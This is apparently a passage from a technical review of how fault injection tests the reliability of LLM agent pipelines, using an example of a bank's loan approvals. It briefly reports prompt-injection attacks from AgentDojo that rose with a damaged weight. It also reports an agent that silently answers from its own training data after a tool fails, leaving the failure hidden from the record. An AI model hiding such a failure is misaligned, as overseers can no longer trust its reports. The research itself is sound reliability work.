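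| Zhou and colleagues | Messages between agents | DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B | 100 tasks, 15,882 runs with a fault |
| Rubey and colleagues | Model weights | Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B, Granite4.1-30B | 218 tasks, 6,814 runs, over 4,300 of them with a fault |

Only the first study includes large commercial models from 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The others used older or fairly small models, so their failure rates may not apply to the strongest current systems.

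Other tools differ mainly in where they inject faults. According to Zhou and colleagues, AgentChaos modifies the language model's responses, while MAS-FIRE includes message faults in a broader list of faults in multi-agent systems. Zhou and colleagues also describe a tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues that injects faults at the boundaries of agents, tools and models. The tool traces the effects with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does.

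Such records are necessary because planned faults don't always happen. In the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 318 of 16,200 scheduled faults never reached their target. If a run ended before the chosen message was due, the injector had nothing to change. Counting those runs would have mixed the effect of the fault with the effect of whatever ended the run.

A fault injected far below the agent may also disappear or change form before reaching it. In a separate test of 3,600 runs, Zhou and colleagues disturbed the network under the agents instead of the messages. In 36% of the runs, the receiving agent showed none of the symptoms they were tracking. A fixed network delay sometimes produced a late message and sometimes a timeout. Corrupted network packets never led an agent to accept a corrupted message. To test how the policy check handles a wrong income, an experimenter should therefore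 change the income in the record, not the packets that carry it.

The injector itself can disturb the agent, so Iannillo and colleagues ran every task without the proxy and again with a proxy that changed nothing. They found no significant difference in scores after correcting for multiple comparisons, but could not exclude a slight effect in one of the six combinations of model and agent framework.

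### Which faults to inject

The simplest fault is an explicit error, such as a timeout or an error code. A reply can also be incomplete, in the wrong format, or out of date, like last year's payslip. The hardest fault to notice is a reply in the right format with the wrong content, such as an income given as 7,400 instead of 2,400.

Three of the tool injectors choose among these faults in very different proportions:

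| Kind of fault | *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* | Gupta, medium setting | Iannillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, timeout or long delay | 90% | 50% | 81% |
| Incomplete, empty or wrong format | 10% | 35% | 4% |
| Stale data | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Right format, wrong content | 0% | 0% | 15% |

A high score on the first two injectors therefore says nothing about whether an agent would question a wrong income.

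MAST, the classification of multi-agent failures that the synthetic runs for TraceToChain imitated, is one source of ideas for more realistic faults. It sorts failures from recorded runs into 14 types in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. An injector can reproduce some of the conditions behind these failures, for example by withholding a message so that one agent lacks information that another has. But MAST classifies failures, not the faults that cause them, and several faults can lead to the same failure. Its frequencies are also shares of the failures in a particular collection of runs, so a bank can't use them as the chance of a fault per call.

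Iannillo and colleagues used problems reported by software developers to estimate how often different kinds of failure occur. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools and had GPT-4o classify each thread by the type of failure and how long the failure lasted. Two researchers labelled a sample of 117 threads and agreed closely with each other. Of the 13,824 failures that the injector could reproduce, 71% were explicit errors and 91% were permanent, meaning they recurred until somebody fixed the cause.

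These shares don't measure how often tools fail in use. Developers are more likely to report a fault that happens every time than one that goes away on a retry, and they can't report a wrong value that nobody noticed. Iannillo and colleagues therefore treat their mix of faults as a stress test.

### A 20% fault rate that leaves 2% for the agent

With the default settings in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, each tool call has a 20% chance of a fault, and up to three recovery attempts reduce the chance of a lasting fault to 2.1%. In a run of 20 calls, the chance of at least one lasting fault is 1 − 0.979²⁰, or about 35%. Without the recovery attempts, it would be about 99%.

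In the published pseudocode, the injector makes these attempts, although the protocol describes them as retries by the agent. When a random draw comes out as a recovery, the injector makes the real call and returns the correct result. The agent notices at most a delay of 0.3 seconds and has nothing to recover from. This happens with 89.5% of the injected faults, whatever the agent's abilities.

The study measures robustness by retention, which is accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. Most of the 15 models scored close to 1 on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and high on GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks such as web research. Robustness to faults had no clear relationship with task difficulty on GAIA. Scores differed much more between models when the instructions were reworded than when faults were injected. The study describes it as counterintuitive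 that models handle technical failures well but struggle with paraphrased instructions.

The injector's design explains at least part of this. An agent that failed after every lasting fault would still keep about 90% of its accuracy on tasks with five tool calls. An agent that repeated each failed call would do far better, because the injector draws again for every call and the second attempt works with probability 0.979. Over 20 calls, the chance that any request fails twice in a row is less than 1%.

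Small samples also make the scores less reliable. The τ-bench part used only 26 tasks, because another group had found errors in many of the original ones. If an agent solved 20 of them without faults and 19 with faults, its retention would be 0.95, but the one-task difference could be due to chance. The study notes that its faults cover only a small part of what agents encounter in use, and leave out changes such as a new version of a tool's interface.

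The results are good evidence that recent models can cope with an occasional tool error when retrying works, but they do not show that the models could cope with errors in one in five calls.

### Longer tasks meet more faults

If each call has the same chance p of a fault, a task with n calls meets at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Chance of a fault per call | 5 calls | 20 calls | 50 calls |
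|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% (lasting faults after the injector's own retries) | 10% | 35% | 65% |
| 17.5% (medium setting in Gupta) | 62% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% (no retries) | 67% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Even among short tasks, the chance of a fault can vary considerably with the number of tool calls. The scheduling tasks in Gupta's benchmark needed 2.1 tool calls on average and the travel tasks 5.4. If each call had a 17.5% chance of a fault, about a third of runs with the scheduling average and almost two-thirds of runs with the travel average would include at least one fault.

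A lower score on long tasks therefore doesn't show that an agent handles each fault worse in those tasks. If lasting faults occurred on 2.1% of calls and were always fatal, the same agent would retain 90% of its accuracy on five-call tasks and 65% on 20-call tasks.

The agent also influences how many faults it encounters, since every retry is another call that can go wrong. In the MCP test, gpt-oss-120B encountered an average of 4.6 faults per run and gpt-oss-20B encountered 3.9. The larger model completed slightly fewer runs under faults, 91.1% compared with 95.6%. Iannillo and colleagues suggest that encountering more faults could explain part of the gap, but the larger model also completed fewer runs when no faults were injected, and its longer outputs used more of the limited context window.

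Injecting exactly one fault per run, as Zhou and colleagues did, separates how often an agent encounters faults from how well it handles them. This gives the chance of failure for a given fault, which a bank can combine with its own fault rate and task length. If an injector decides on each call whether to add a fault, the experimenter should at least report how many faults occurred in each run.

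### Faults that a retry can fix

In Gupta's test, the agent received each error and had to respond to it. He compared two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the agent criticises its own failed attempts. The tasks covered scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A program checked the final state of the database, so no language model had to judge the results.

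ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 explicit faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). Gupta suggests that Reflexion recovered less often because it is more complex. That is possible, but a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight if the two were equally good at recovering. The counts exclude altered replies, such as partial data, so they cover only faults that the agent could easily see.

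A second experiment used one kind of fault at a time, with 80 runs for each:

| Faults injected | Successful runs out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 |
| Partial replies only | 78 |
| Mixed | 77 |
| Rate limits only | 75 |

Agents completed at least 94% of these short tasks under every kind of fault. Gupta concludes that rate limits, where a tool refuses further requests for a while, do the most damage. That conclusion is less certain, because the largest difference in the table is four runs, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about a fifth of the time.

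He also reports that faults lowered success by 7.5 percentage points with ReAct and 10 with Reflexion. This is hard to reconcile with the 77 successes in 80 runs under mixed faults, since that rate is about 96% and the baseline without faults was 96.9%. The main experiment also reworded many of the tasks, so perhaps most of the loss occurred when an agent faced both unfamiliar wording and a faulty tool.

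### Faults that persist

Results are much worse when retrying does not help. In the MCP test, the injector chose a fault at random at the first tool call, and if the fault was permanent, it also affected every later call. The average task completion score fell 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. In 55 of the 450 runs, the agent encountered no fault, usually because it never called a tool or because the injector chose an intermittent fault that never occurred. Excluding those runs, the drop was 67%.

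Across both models and all three agent frameworks, 93% of runs with injected faults still finished with an answer, compared with 98% when the proxy changed nothing. A bank that monitored only whether its pipeline finished would have seen little wrong. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, graded the answers, so the exact scores are less certain than the results of a database check would be. But a fall of almost five points in the scores is far larger than the usual disagreement between gradings.

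The number of faults in a run had almost no relationship with its score, possibly because the first permanent fault causes most of the harm. Once a tool has failed this way, it fails on every later call, so retrying it is useless. After a failed call, the agents tried a different tool 57% of the time, repeated the same tool 21% of the time and stopped using tools 22% of the time. In 38 runs, an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and one run contained 12 consecutive retries.

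Iannillo and colleagues also read the reasoning that gpt-oss-120B wrote in one of the frameworks. The reasoning often suggested that the parameters were wrong, and the model tried again with a small change. It did not identify whether a fault was permanent or temporary in any of the examples they examined. A simple rule in the agent's software, such as stopping after two identical errors and passing the file to a person, would not depend on that diagnosis.

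According to the study's title, scale does not improve fault tolerance. The evidence is a comparison of two models of different sizes from the same family. The estimated difference in the share of the score they retained was −0.009, but the 95% interval ran from −0.39 to 0.37, so either model could still have a considerable advantage. The comparison shows no benefit from size in these two models, and it can't establish whether larger models would tolerate faults better.

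Being able to retry also matters for messages between agents. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 73.4% of runs failed after a message timed out, whereas Gupta's agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with tool timeouts. The studies used different models and tasks, but they also differed in whether agents could recover. Gupta's agents could call the tool again. In the message study, the timeout interrupted the handover of finished evidence, and most workflows had no way to request it again.

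### Faults that nobody notices

An obvious fault gives the pipeline a reason to stop or call a person, even if the agent can't repair it. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted silent failures, in which the workflow carried on without any immediate sign of trouble and later failed. Of 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent. The share depended heavily on the type of fault:

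| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Message arrives with content missing | 76.2% |
| Message arrives with altered content | 26.3% |
| Old message arrives again | 10.0% |
| Request for work never arrives | 2.3% |
| Finished evidence arrives too late or never | 0% |

Missing content alone accounted for about 70% of the silent failures. In the loan pipeline, an example would be a record that includes the applicant's income but is missing the field for existing debts. The record is still readable, so a policy check that doesn't require every field might approve the loan. A program that rejects records with missing fields would catch this without a language model. Altered content is harder to catch, because a field changed to 7,400 would still pass that check.

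The definition of failure affects these figures. Some tasks required the agents to support their answer with evidence. In one example, a message lost three pieces of required evidence and the verifying agent accepted it, so the run counted as a failure even though the final answer was correct. This standard suits a bank that has to justify its decisions to an auditor, but it gives a higher failure rate than testing the answer alone.

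The MCP test provides indirect evidence that agents fail to notice wrong content. One of its faults replaced about a third of the words in a tool's reply with random values of the same type. Runs with a permanent fault of this type contained 7.5 faulty calls on average, compared with 4.2 for permanent explicit errors. The agents apparently kept using the tool because its replies looked like successes. But some of the extra calls may have been attempts to check a suspicious result, and Iannillo and colleagues did not directly measure whether agents noticed the wrong content.

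An agent can also turn an obvious fault into a silent one. In one run, gpt-oss-120B could not reach a tool that lists academic conferences, so it answered using what it had learned in training. The grader gave it 9.4 out of 10 for completing the task and 9.8 for appropriate use of tools. The answer was good because the model's training had covered well-known conferences. If a loan agent lost access to the bank's lending policy and did the same, it might apply a rule that the bank had since changed, and the customer's file would not show that the policy tool had failed.

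Zhou's group tested silent faults on three models and the MCP group on two, none of them a flagship commercial model. The injector used on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never returned a wrong value in the right format. These experiments therefore don't show how often the strongest models would notice that an income of 7,400 doesn't match the rest of a file.

### Damage inside the model

Bits stored in computer memory sometimes flip by accident. Many graphics processors can correct one wrong bit in a stored value but not two, so Rubey and colleagues flipped two. They used three benchmarks. In HomeBench, a model controls devices in a smart home. AgentDojo tests agents against malicious instructions hidden in their data. Agentic Misalignment puts a model in situations where it could choose a harmful action.

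Most of the damage was mild on average. With Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy on HomeBench fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, a retention of 0.94. The model generated 51% more text on average, mostly because in a few runs it repeated a single token (a unit of text) until it reached its limit. These token storms accounted for 96% of the additional text across all three benchmarks, so a limit on repeated tokens could save a bank most of the extra cost.

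On AgentDojo, where an agent can take several turns, no run with a token storm succeeded. After a malformed tool call, the two Qwen models still succeeded in about a quarter of runs, but Granite4.1-30B did so in only 3.3%. In some cases the agent noticed that its intended change had not happened and tried again. In others it compared its call with the tool's specification and corrected the format.

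Neither method helps when a call is valid but its content is wrong. Rubey and colleagues found runs in which the damaged model misread a number, updated a transaction without justification or sent an urgent report to the wrong place, while otherwise writing normally. They don't report how often this happened, so an analyst can't yet estimate the probability of such errors.

Averages over random faults can also hide a dangerous one. Hidden malicious instructions succeeded 32.5% of the time across all the damaged copies of Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 32.7% in the undamaged model. The researchers then took one fault that had already led to a successful attack and ran the model with that fault on every AgentDojo task. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time instead of 31%, and on tasks involving the messaging service Slack, the rate rose from 57% to 92%. The model's success rate on its ordinary tasks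 barely changed, from 56% to 58%.

They chose that fault for its effect, so it isn't evidence of how common such faults are. But it shows why the analyst should treat damaged weights differently from a failed tool call. A bank's model keeps a damaged weight until somebody reloads the model, so every loan file in the meantime passes through the weakened model. In a two-level simulation, the damage therefore belongs in the outer loop.

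## What decides whether an early error reaches the final output?

In the message tests by Zhou and colleagues, about one in five disturbed runs still completed its task. That average can't be assumed to hold for another pipeline, because it doesn't explain why some errors disappear and others reach the final output. More recent experiments have varied where the fault enters, what information later stages have access to and how many agents receive the same error.

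### Scoring each position in a workflow

Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, studied where to place verifiers, which are extra model calls that check or revise a stage's output. Checking every stage is expensive, since in their measurements a single verifier raised the cost of a task by up to 53 times and its running time by up to 29 times. To decide which stages to check, they measured how much an error at each one damages the final answer.

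They treat a workflow as a graph, in which each node is a subtask and each edge carries one node's output to another. To score a node, they:

1. run the whole workflow normally and record the final answer;
2. apply a randomly chosen fault to that node;
3. run everything downstream again;
4. record how far the accuracy of the final answer fell.

A node's vulnerability is the average fall over many faults. About 53% of the faults replaced the node's output with a wrong one, 29% changed its instructions and 19% removed context it had received from earlier nodes. The researchers based this mix on the failure frequencies in MAST. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero so that they would be less likely to mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the fault.

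Across more than 100 workflows and 15,000 recorded runs, the last node was the most vulnerable, followed by the first. Nodes in between were the least vulnerable because later nodes could often correct their errors. Vulnerability rose with the number of inputs a node combined, but the number of nodes that received its output made little difference. In the loan pipeline, the agent that releases the money is the last node, so no later stage can catch its mistakes.

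*Sherlock* uses these findings to decide where to place verifiers. It puts the first on the last node and the second on the first node, then adds verifiers to the remaining nodes in order of how many inputs they combine until the budget runs out. With the same budget, this gave higher final accuracy than placing verifiers at random or at even intervals.

The rule leaves out how often each node makes an error. Suppose extraction makes an error in 2% of files and 40% of those errors spoil the decision, while the last agent makes an error in 0.5% of files and 90% of those errors spoil it. Extraction then causes 8 bad decisions per 1,000 files and the last agent causes 4.5. If a verifier would catch the same share of errors in either place, the bank should put its first verifier on extraction, even though an error by the last agent is more than twice as likely to spoil the decision.

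Verifiers can also make the output less accurate. On a tool-use benchmark, Ro and colleagues sampled several answers and had a judge model write out the majority view. Accuracy fell from 65.8% to 39.7%, partly because the judge often failed to follow formatting instructions.

### Four stages and one wrong value

Position alone doesn't explain why later stages correct some errors and pass on others. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues tested whether re-derivability is one reason. They define it as how much of what it needs a stage can rebuild from the original problem.

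The pipeline solved 120 school arithmetic problems from the GSM-Hard benchmark. The first stage extracted the relevant facts, the second set up the calculation, the third computed the result and the fourth formatted the answer. In the strict version, each stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output. The injector always added a false intermediate step and a wrong answer to the first stage's output.

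The researchers then showed the original problem to one, two or all three of the later stages, without changing the fault or anything else in the pipeline. They ran every version with and without the fault on four open-weight models, with the models' extended reasoning mode switched off. In this table, "hidden" means that no later stage saw the problem and "shown" means that all three did:

| Model | Hidden: accuracy without fault | Hidden: with fault | Hidden: retention | Shown: accuracy without fault | Shown: with fault | Shown: retention |
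|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 20.8% | 0.368 | 86.7% | 60.0% | 0.692 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 20.0% | 0.289 | 80.8% | 57.5% | 0.711 |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% | 19.2% | 0.230 | 82.5% | 58.3% | 0.707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.667 | 38.3% | 36.7% | 0.957 |

With Qwen3-14B, the main model, the faulty pipeline solved 25 problems when the later stages could not see the question and 72 when they could. Most of the improvement came from showing the question to the stage immediately after the fault, which raised accuracy from 20.8% to 53.3% and added only about 60 tokens to an average of 918 per problem.

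Even when all three later stages received the question, the fault lowered the scores of the first three models by 23 to 27 percentage points each.

The effect also varied with the kind of task. On true-or-false logic problems, Qwen3-14B retained 0.975 of its accuracy even in the strict pipeline. On problems that required tracking movements on a grid, it retained only 0.025, and still only 0.225 when it was shown the problem. Bu and colleagues point out that one wrong step can do only limited damage when there are two possible answers. The fault was also weaker in tasks whose text contained no numbers, because it did not force a wrong final answer there.

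### Content or length

Showing the problem also makes the prompt longer, and the extra length alone might have helped. To test this, Bu and colleagues replaced some or all of the problem's words with blanks, which kept the number of word positions the same and the prompt length similar.

Qwen3-14B's retention rose from 0.221 with every word blanked to 0.433 with half the words visible and 0.692 with all of them visible. Phi-4's retention was 0.222 with fully blanked prompts and 0.707 with readable ones, even though the blanked prompts were about 3% longer. The later stages therefore needed the content of the problem, and extra text without it did not help.

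Giving each stage the full message history does not make up for leaving out the original question. In another version, every stage received the outputs of all earlier stages but not the question. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy under the fault was about 22%, compared with 21% in the strict pipeline, because the history contained only the wrong message and what the other stages had built on it. Most widely used agent frameworks pass on more than the previous message, and some include the task itself, so the strict pipeline is a harsher test than many real systems face.

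### What retention can hide

Retention compares accuracy with and without a fault, so it can change even if the pipeline handles the fault no better. The results for Qwen3-14B show this:

| Later stages that saw the problem | Accuracy without fault | Accuracy with fault | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 20.8% | 0.368 |
| One | 70.0% | 53.3% | 0.762 |
| Two | 86.7% | 60.0% | 0.692 |
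| Three | 86.7% | 60.0% | 0.692 |

Showing the problem to a second stage helped the pipeline solve more problems both with the fault and without it. Retention still fell from 0.762 to 0.692, because accuracy rose more without the fault than with it. Choosing the version with the higher retention would therefore mean choosing the one that gives more wrong answers.

The choice of denominator also matters. Dividing the 60.0% in the last row by the strict pipeline's 56.7% gives 1.059. This ratio combines the harm from the fault with the benefit of seeing the problem, so a value above 1 doesn't mean the fault improved the pipeline.

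A raw failure rate includes failures that would have happened without the fault. With the fault, the strict pipeline failed on 79% of problems with Qwen3-14B and 81% with Phi-4. Without it, the pipeline failed on 43% and 17%, so the fault added 36 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 64 for Phi-4. An analyst who multiplies the fault's frequency by 79% would blame the fault for many failures it didn't cause. For a bank comparing ways to prevent a fault, the added failures are the relevant figure.

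Llama-3.1-8B's retention of 0.667 in the strict pipeline is far higher than the other models', but this is not evidence that it resists errors. The model had few correct answers to lose, because it solved only 24 problems without the fault and 16 with it. The 95% interval for its retention runs from 0.407 to 1.000, so the test did not detect an effect of the fault.

### When splitting the task causes the loss

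The researchers also gave each model the whole problem in a single call. With no injected faults, three of the four models solved more problems in one call than in the strict pipeline. Qwen3-14B solved 83.3% in one call and 56.7% in the pipeline, compared with 81.7% and 69.2% for Qwen3-8B and 51.7% and 20.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Phi-4 did slightly better in the pipeline, but the difference could be due to chance.

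Much of the apparent recovery from the fault may therefore have been recovery from errors caused by the pipeline's own design. With Qwen3-14B, showing the problem to the later stages raised accuracy by 39 percentage points with the fault and 30 points without it, a difference too small to rule out chance. With Phi-4, showing the problem raised accuracy by 39 points with the fault and did not help without it, which is much clearer evidence of recovery from the fault. Qwen3-14B also gave a clearer result in a shorter, three-stage pipeline, where the gain was 43 points with the fault and zero without it.

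A strict pipeline loses information at each handover, so later stages may fail even when every message is correct. In the loan example, the extraction agent might correctly record a monthly income of 2,400 but omit that the job ends in June. Fault injection alone would not reveal this loss, because the loss occurs in runs both with and without the fault. Comparing the pipeline with a single call reveals it, at least for tasks that fit into one call.

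These results come from fairly small models and problems with checkable answers. The researchers also wrote their analysis plan after seeing the main accuracy curves, but before running any statistical tests. The gains under the fault are much larger than the four-problem variation between repeated runs, but the size of the effect in a document pipeline with stronger models is unknown.

### A checker needs something to check against

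Bu and colleagues also added an inspector, an agent whose job was to review the work and correct errors. One version of the inspector could see the original problem and the other could not:

| Model | Faulty pipeline, no inspector | Inspector without the problem | Inspector with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 20.8% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 77.5% |
| Phi-4 | 18.3% | 17.5% | 78.3% |
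| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 5.8% | 41.7% |

With the two Qwen models, the inspector without access to the problem did not change the result on any question. When there was no fault to find, it lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points with Phi-4 and 13 with Llama-3.1-8B.

If the extraction step misreads an income of 2,400 on a payslip as 7,400, a policy check that receives only the extracted record can't detect the error, because 7,400 is a plausible income. A range check would catch an income of 740,000, but catching a moderate error requires the payslip or another document.

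An agent may have evidence of an error and still not use it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues traced errors through 95 recorded failures. Of the failed runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, 90% contained evidence that contradicted the error, but no agent used it. They studied only failures, so this doesn't show how often such evidence prevents one. It does suggest that a bank should require the policy check to compare the record with the payslip field by field, instead of just adding the payslip to its context.

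Misread information may also take more steps to cause a visible problem than invented information. In one collection of these failures, a misread observation took a median of 8.5 steps to produce a visible symptom, while a fabricated fact took 5, though the first figure comes from only ten cases. A long gap would matter for a loan agent because it might release the money before anyone saw a problem.

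### Combining the responses of individual agents

Rerunning a complete pipeline for every possible fault and layout soon takes a lot of computation. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA), a method that measures how each agent responds to an error and uses those measurements to calculate the effect on the whole system.

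REPA compares two runs on the same question, one with an injected error and one without. Another language model, called the observer, scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the runs. It gives separate scores between 0 and 1 for factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to the source and irrelevance.

From these pairs of runs, REPA estimates two things for each agent v:

input change = Aᵥ × (change from the injected error and from earlier agents' outputs)

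output change = Mᵥ × input change

The matrix Aᵥ describes how errors from different sources combine in the agent's input, and Mᵥ describes how the agent reduces or enlarges them. They are matrices because one kind of error can lead to another, such as when a wrong fact makes an answer irrelevant.

With a single kind of error, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose extraction passes on 0.8 of a change in its input, the policy check 0.5 and the approving agent 0.9. The change in the final output is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.36 of the original change. If the approving agent also reads the extracted record directly, with a weight of 0.3, this second route adds 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.216, for a total of 0.576. The policy check halves the error on its own route but doesn't affect the copy that bypasses it.

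The general formula adds up all the routes in the same way:

ŷ = C(I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ)MBz

Here z is the injected change, B specifies where it enters, and M contains the responses of all the agents. W carries a change from one agent's output through the next agent, so W² covers routes with two such steps. L is the number of steps in the longest route, and C selects the final output. If agents work in rounds, REPA counts each call as a new agent, so the sum always ends.

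### Good rankings and rough magnitudes

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on questions that they had not used to fit it. They compared it with direct regression, which predicts the final change from the injected change without looking at the agents in between:

| | Rank correlation, REPA | Rank correlation, direct regression | Average error, REPA | Average error, direct regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
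| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that REPA ranked all the test conditions, such as different workflows and injection points, correctly by susceptibility. REPA ranked them much better than direct regression did, but it predicted the size of each change only slightly better, and an average error of 0.23 is large on a scale from 0 to 1.

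The two results are compatible because the correlation uses averages over many questions, while the error applies to individual questions, which are noisier. A method can also predict every value too low and still rank them correctly. In tests on ten subject areas, the correlation for questions about photosynthesis was 0.82, with an average error of 0.39. For questions about DNA, the correlation was 0.93, with an average error of 0.02.

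REPA's predictions measure how much the content changes, and Yu and colleagues state explicitly that they are not failure probabilities. The approving agent could rewrite a whole letter without altering the decision, while changing one digit of an income could turn a rejection into an approval. If the bank's policy requires an income of 3,000, a change from 2,400 to 2,900 doesn't affect the decision, but a change to 3,100 reverses it. A model that scales changes up and down can't represent a threshold like that. To obtain a probability, the bank would have to record how often changes of each predicted size led to wrong decisions.

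The predictions also depend on the observer. In the main prediction tests, the observer received information about the intended injection and was told not to treat it as evidence, but the information could still have influenced its scores. The researchers later checked how well observers agreed with stronger models, but caution that this does not validate the earlier measurements.

Judging messages between agents is difficult. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that penalised agents for mentioning other agents' mistakes. If the policy check wrote "the record gives 7,400, but the payslip gives 2,400", such a judge might penalise the policy check for the wrong figure it had caught.

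REPA currently seems most useful for deciding which agents to inspect. In a separate test, the researchers disabled one agent and used a version of the method to find it. They succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 43% when they looked only at how much each agent's own output had changed. The simpler approach often flagged agents that had only received bad input.

### An error that every agent receives

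In the arithmetic experiment, the original problem was always correct, so any stage that received it had a chance to correct an earlier error. But with the bank's bad scan, a policy check that reads the same payslip may misread it too.

Yu and colleagues injected false information into six kinds of workflow that answered questions from several documents. Averaged over the six workflows, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent that read the shared input received the same error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

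Part of the gap arises simply because more agents received false information. But a shared error also removes the correct copies that would let agents contradict each other. Suppose three agents vote on a loan application. An agent with the wrong income makes the wrong decision 80% of the time, and one with the correct income does so 5% of the time. If the agents decide independently once they have their information, the majority is wrong with these probabilities:

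| Agents with the wrong income | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| One | 7.9% |
| All three | 89.6% |

A vote among three agents protects the bank well against an error in one of them. When all three share the error, the vote is wrong more often than a single misinformed agent would be, because the other two usually outvote an agent that happens to decide correctly.

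An analyst who injects errors at one agent at a time would measure the 7.9%, which would understate the risk for bad scans by a factor of 11. The product rule has the same weakness because it assumes independence.

Shared errors can account for much of the total loss even if they are uncommon. If a shared error typically costs 20 points, an isolated one typically costs 3, and one error in ten is shared, the average loss is 4.7 points, and shared errors account for 43% of it. A bank therefore needs to record what fraction of its errors come from shared sources.

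### How much the workflow's shape matters

The same shared error reduced accuracy much more in one workflow than in another. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages with many others, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with rounds of feedback. The mesh was slightly more accurate without the error, so a bank that compared the two on clean files would probably choose the mesh, even though it is riskier.

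A larger model did not remove the problem. Without errors, Qwen3.5-122B had the highest accuracy in every workflow, but a shared error still lowered its accuracy by 21 to 33 points.

Other evidence suggests that the way agents are connected matters less. Bu and colleagues compared 30 layouts on a set of mathematics problems and searched for the most robust ones. The layouts they selected retained 98.5% of their accuracy under injected faults, while randomly chosen layouts retained 99.1%. However, most of the layouts already handled the faults well, so the search had little to improve. In four layouts, the injected fault could not reach any later stage.

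When the wrong value was injected at different stages of the strict arithmetic pipeline, Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 20.8% for the first stage, 20.0% for the second, 32.5% for the third and 1.7% for the fourth. The last stage was the most vulnerable, as in *Sherlock*, but the second was no safer than the first. An error at a middle stage is less likely to affect the final answer only if a later stage can correct it.

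### What a transition probability has to include

The experiments suggest that a Markov model of the loan pipeline needs more than a single probability or rate for the move from "record wrong and unnoticed" to "loan wrongly approved". The chance depends on whether the next stage has access to the source, whether the source is correct, and whether the stage compares the record with the source.

Suppose 60% of wrong incomes come from extraction mistakes on readable payslips and 40% from illegible scans. The policy check and the approving agent each have a chance to catch the error. A stage catches 85% of errors if it has a readable source to compare with the record, and 10% if it does not. The table gives the share of errors that get past both stages:

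| What the later stages see | Readable payslip | Illegible scan | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the record | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Payslip at the policy check | 13.5% | 81% | 40.5% |
| Payslip at both stages | 2.3% | 81% | 33.8% |
| Bank statement at the policy check | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% |

Showing the payslip to one stage halves the number of errors that get through. Showing it to a second stage adds little because almost all the remaining errors come from illegible scans. A bank statement is more useful because it is a separate source, unaffected by a bad scan of the payslip.

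A model with only one "record wrong" state would underestimate how many errors get through. When both stages have the payslip, each misses 45% of errors on average, so the model would multiply 0.45 by 0.45 and predict that 20% get through. The correct figure is 33.8%, because most of the errors that the first stage misses are ones the second stage can't catch either. As with easy and hard errors, the two kinds of wrong record need separate states. To estimate the two sets of probabilities, the bank would have to inject both kinds of fault, changing the extracted record in some tests and the scanned payslip in others.

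## Does a longer run fail at a constant rate?

Tests of agents are often much shorter than the work the agents will do, so an analyst who wants the failure probability of a long run has to extrapolate. The simplest assumption is that a run has the same chance e of failing at every step, whatever has happened so far. The chance of getting through T steps is then:

P(success) = (1 − e)^T

If the failure rate is constant, the product rule applies with equal stages, so doubling the length of a run squares its success probability. An agent that succeeds in 90% of 10-step runs would succeed in 81% of 20-step runs and 66% of 40-step runs. These figures are too high if the failure rate rises during a run and too low if it falls.

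### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued for a constant failure rate using data from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had tested agents on 170 mostly technical tasks and estimated how long each task would take a person. It fits a curve to each agent's results and reports a 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

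Ord found that an exponential curve, which has one parameter, fitted these results roughly as well as METR's curve, which has two. If the failure rate is constant, the 50% horizon is a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord explains this by describing a long task as a chain of subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole task. This would also mean that agents seldom recover from earlier mistakes.

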